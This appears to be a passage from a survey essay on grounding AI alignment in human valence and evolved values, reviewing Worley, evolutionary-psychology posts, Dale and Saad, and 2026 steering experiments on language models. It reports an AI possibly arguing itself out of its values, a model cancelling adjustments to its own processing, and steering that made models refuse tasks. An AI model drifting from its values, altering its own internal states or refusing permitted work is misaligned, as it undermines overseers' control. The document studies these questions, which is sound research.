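Gordon Worley, in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, still bases values mainly on evolved signals but adds a step between the two. He starts from Carruthers's 2018 paper and agrees that valence underlies choice. But he thinks Carruthers explains something simple in terms of something complicated by saying that valence represents value. Worley thinks the brain consists largely of control systems, each of which sends a positive signal when it moves toward its set point. He thinks that what people call their values is the experience of adding these signals up.

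In his model, each of a person's control systems produces a valence in a perceived state of the world, and a function represents that valence as a number. An aggregation function combines these numbers into a single score, and the person prefers states with higher scores. An AI is aligned with the person if it ranks states the same way the person does.

Suppose an excellent dinner eaten alone scores 3 for food and −1 for company, and a poor dinner with friends scores 1 for food and 2 for company. If the brain adds the scores, the dinner with friends is preferred, by 3 to 2. If it counts food twice, the dinner alone is preferred, by 5 to 4. An AI that read every signal perfectly would therefore still need to know how the brain combines them to work out which dinner the person prefers. Worley regards this as a question for neuroscience, and he prefers such questions to philosophical ones.

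He acknowledges that the model has other limits. It ranks every possible state of the world at once, which no brain could do, and treats values as if they existed outside time. It also doesn't say which values would be best for a person to have. He presents the proposal as a bet that neuroscience will support his account of valence.

A commenter objects that most people would refuse to press a button that pumped heroin into their brain, even though the resulting state might have the highest valence of all. This refusal is a learned preference that valence helped to train. It doesn't maximise valence, but it is as much a human value as any other. Finding such preferences would require studying what people do and say, which brings back the problem of inferring values from behaviour. Worley answers that a detailed model of the brain would at least allow smaller assumptions than watching people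 from outside does.

That is plausible, but the main problem with heroin is what the model should rank, rather than a lack of detail. It has to rank either the state the drug would produce or the person's present thought of taking it, and these can differ completely. Byrnes's account, in which thoughts are scored, better explains why someone would refuse heroin. But the AI would then be serving the person's current assessments, which can be wrong about other things.

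### An evolutionary definition of human values

*2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, a post in a series on alignment, appeals more directly to biology. It argues that physics and chemistry describe how things are and contain no goals, while psychology is full of them, so goals must have appeared somewhere between the two. The obvious place is evolution, which produces organisms that act as if they were trying to survive and reproduce. An evolved creature has its own interests, but an AI is constructed, so a well-made one should take its purpose from its makers, as a bridge does.

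The post compares the evolutionary "ought" to an engineer's remark that a bridge ought to have thicker beams, meaning that the bridge won't do its job without them. It explicitly sets aside the normative authority of "ought" as irrelevant to alignment.

That would be reasonable if everyone agreed about the job. An AI that inherited the raiders' goals would be an excellent tool for raiding, and in the engineering sense of "ought" there would be nothing wrong with it. Somebody still has to decide whose goals the AI should serve, and which of those goals, and they can't settle that by knowing where goals come from. The post also describes a constructed agent's purpose as maximising its makers' evolutionary fitness. The E-Coli Test warns against that target, and an AI pursuing it might sabotage contraception.

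A later and fuller post, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, avoids that mistake. It defines human values as people's evolved preferences, such as a liking for flowers, honesty and temperatures around 75°F, together with the moral intuitions that let them live in groups. It offers this definition to replace coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky's definition depends on a hypothetical process that may never settle on an answer, whereas scientists can study evolved preferences. The post acknowledges that evolutionary psychology is still full of untested stories, and that these preferences leave many questions open.

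The definition is hard to apply to the taste for sugar, which now makes many people ill. An AI following it would have to decide whether to satisfy the craving people have or the one they would have if they had evolved among supermarkets. According to the post, the AI should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more evolved". This reintroduces most of Yudkowsky's proposal for the cases in which evolved preferences go wrong. Damoulas and colleagues' agents had the same difficulty when their environment changed, but the agents' designers knew the correct answer.

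A commenter objects that evolution also gave people ambition, a taste for dominance and loyalty to their own tribe, while concern for all of humanity developed late and never appeared in many cultures. The reply is that an AI should use only the values that nearly everyone shares, and that fairness within a group extends to everybody once the whole world trades together. Yet loyalty to one's own group is about as widely shared as any human trait. Choosing fairness over it may well be right, but that is a moral judgement and doesn't follow from how common the two traits are.

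### If the AI learns where the values came from

People who build an AI around evolved signals must also consider how it will react to an evolutionary explanation of those signals. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines this problem. Debunking arguments, such as Street's and Joyce's, use a value's evolutionary origins to challenge it. Local ones target a single attitude, such as the wish for revenge or the belief that human beings matter more than animals, while others target all of morality.

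If the most ambitious argument succeeds, no one could justifiably give an AI any values, so the alignment problem can't be stated. Dale and Saad don't assume that it succeeds, but they argue that weaker arguments would still affect which values to choose. For example, if people dismiss the interests of digital minds only because their ancestors benefited from favouring their own group, that would be a reason not to build the dismissal into an AI.

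Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments could matter even for an AI aligned with what people want, with no claim that what they want is morally right. Without that claim, an explanation of where the wants came from doesn't obviously undermine them. But people may themselves want to give up values that rest on a bad foundation, and an AI that served their preferences would then have to take debunking arguments into account.

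Their practical worry is that an AI could receive good values and later argue itself out of them. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't prevent this, since it may give the AI the right values without making them stable. Removing debunking arguments from the training data probably won't work either, because their premises are scattered through biology and philosophy, and a capable system could reconstruct the arguments or become suspicious of the gap. Training an AI to accept some debunking arguments is also risky. An AI that learns to reject prejudice against strangers because it comes from tribalism might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. It might even seek out arguments that would replace its values with ones that are easier to satisfy.

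A system built on the affective-taxis hypothesis would be especially vulnerable to debunking arguments, because its model of human values would already include the evolutionary history that these arguments all need as a premise.

Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much. They propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which can act only when nearly all of them agree. In their example, three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers show them invented evidence that the human aversion to early death is an evolutionary accident, and ask whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. One vote against is enough to prevent the killing. This seems a useful safeguard where doing nothing is safe, but Dale and Saad accept that it is less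 suitable for driving on a motorway. The three copies may also be less independent than their different roles suggest, because they share the same training and an argument that persuades one could easily persuade the others.

### Valence-like states in language models

All these proposals treat valence as something in people that an AI has to discover. Recent experiments suggest that language models, which learn by predicting human text, already contain something like it. Berg and Kaiser (2026) report the most informative of these experiments in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They adapted a standard test from animal research, in which an animal receives a drug in one of two compartments and later chooses between them, and ran it on seven models whose internal workings are open to researchers.

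They first had another AI write 56 short passages for each of four pleasant states, including relief and contentment, and four unpleasant ones, including dread and frustration. They recorded each model's internal activity as it processed the passages, then subtracted the average for the unpleasant passages from the average for the pleasant ones to get a direction in the model's activity. In a technique called steering, adding this direction during later processing pushes the model toward the pleasant pattern, and subtracting it pushes the model the other way.

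The model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. Berg and Kaiser steered it only during its visits to one of the zones. They then turned steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. Models preferred the zone they had visited under positive steering, but their own descriptions explain this preference. Steering made the descriptions more cheerful or more frightening, and the models could read them before choosing.

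To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all its descriptions without steering. They applied the steering only while the model reprocessed the finished text, so only the stored results of that processing differed between conditions. This difference alone shifted the choice, and stronger steering shifted it further. In one session, the odds in favour of the steered zone rose from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1, although the model would have chosen that zone anyway. The effect was robust in five of the seven models. In those five, steering of the same strength along other meaningful directions, such as large versus small, had weaker effects.

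In a further test, OLMo-2-32B was given a tool that would cancel an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. It used the tool on about 35 percent of turns under strong negative steering, about 21 percent under weaker negative steering, 4 to 5 percent under positive steering and about 7 percent under steering in a random direction. The model showed little tendency to obtain positive steering for itself. It did so in 13.5 percent of conversations, compared with 10 percent when there had been no steering, a difference that could easily be chance. This test is weaker than the one with zones because the model had access to what it had written under steering and may have been reacting to that text.

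Organisms approached and avoided things long before any of them could describe a feeling, but the models seem to develop in the reverse order. Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at different stages of training. Once the model had learned to predict text, it already had a direction for pleasant and unpleasant, but that direction had almost no influence on choice. The influence appeared mainly during preference optimisation, a later stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The version trained only to predict text may have done badly partly because it was poor at answering questions at all. But the effect was still small after the model had learned to follow instructions, so preference training probably supplied most of the link between the direction and choice.

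*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports a similar result from 2026. The researchers rewarded and punished models in a maze designed to have no emotional associations. The internal pattern for punishment aligned with negative emotions, and steering with it made models refuse tasks and describe themselves more negatively. This happened even in models that had never encountered the maze, so the training had drawn on a pattern that was already present. In slides on *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Patrick Butlin suggests that some evaluative patterns in language models come more from modelling characters than from training with rewards. This is compatible with both experiments if training with rewards or preferences mainly connects those patterns to the model's behaviour.

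These results support one part of the evolutionary story. A system can represent things as pleasant or unpleasant before the representation directs its behaviour, and training can then link the two. This counts against the view that valence can only be a command. But the passages that defined the direction were about simmering soup and a clear hospital scan, neither of which benefits a language model. On Demski's theory of meaning, the direction would stand for good and bad as human writers use the words, because the model learned it by predicting those writers.

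The signal seems to mark a zone as a good place, rather than as a place that is good for the model. When Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a woman called Maya made them, steering during her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had. The ratio of the two effects was between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. The models also predicted that a third person, who had never been to either zone, would prefer the one with positive steering. A bacterium's signal, by contrast, can only concern the bacterium itself. Berg and Kaiser say their results don't establish whether the models experience anything.

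An AI that already represents what people find pleasant and unpleasant can learn their values more easily. But it learned that representation from what people write, and writing, like other behaviour, doesn't always reflect what people feel. Someone who praises a dinner party may have enjoyed it, or may just want to be invited again.
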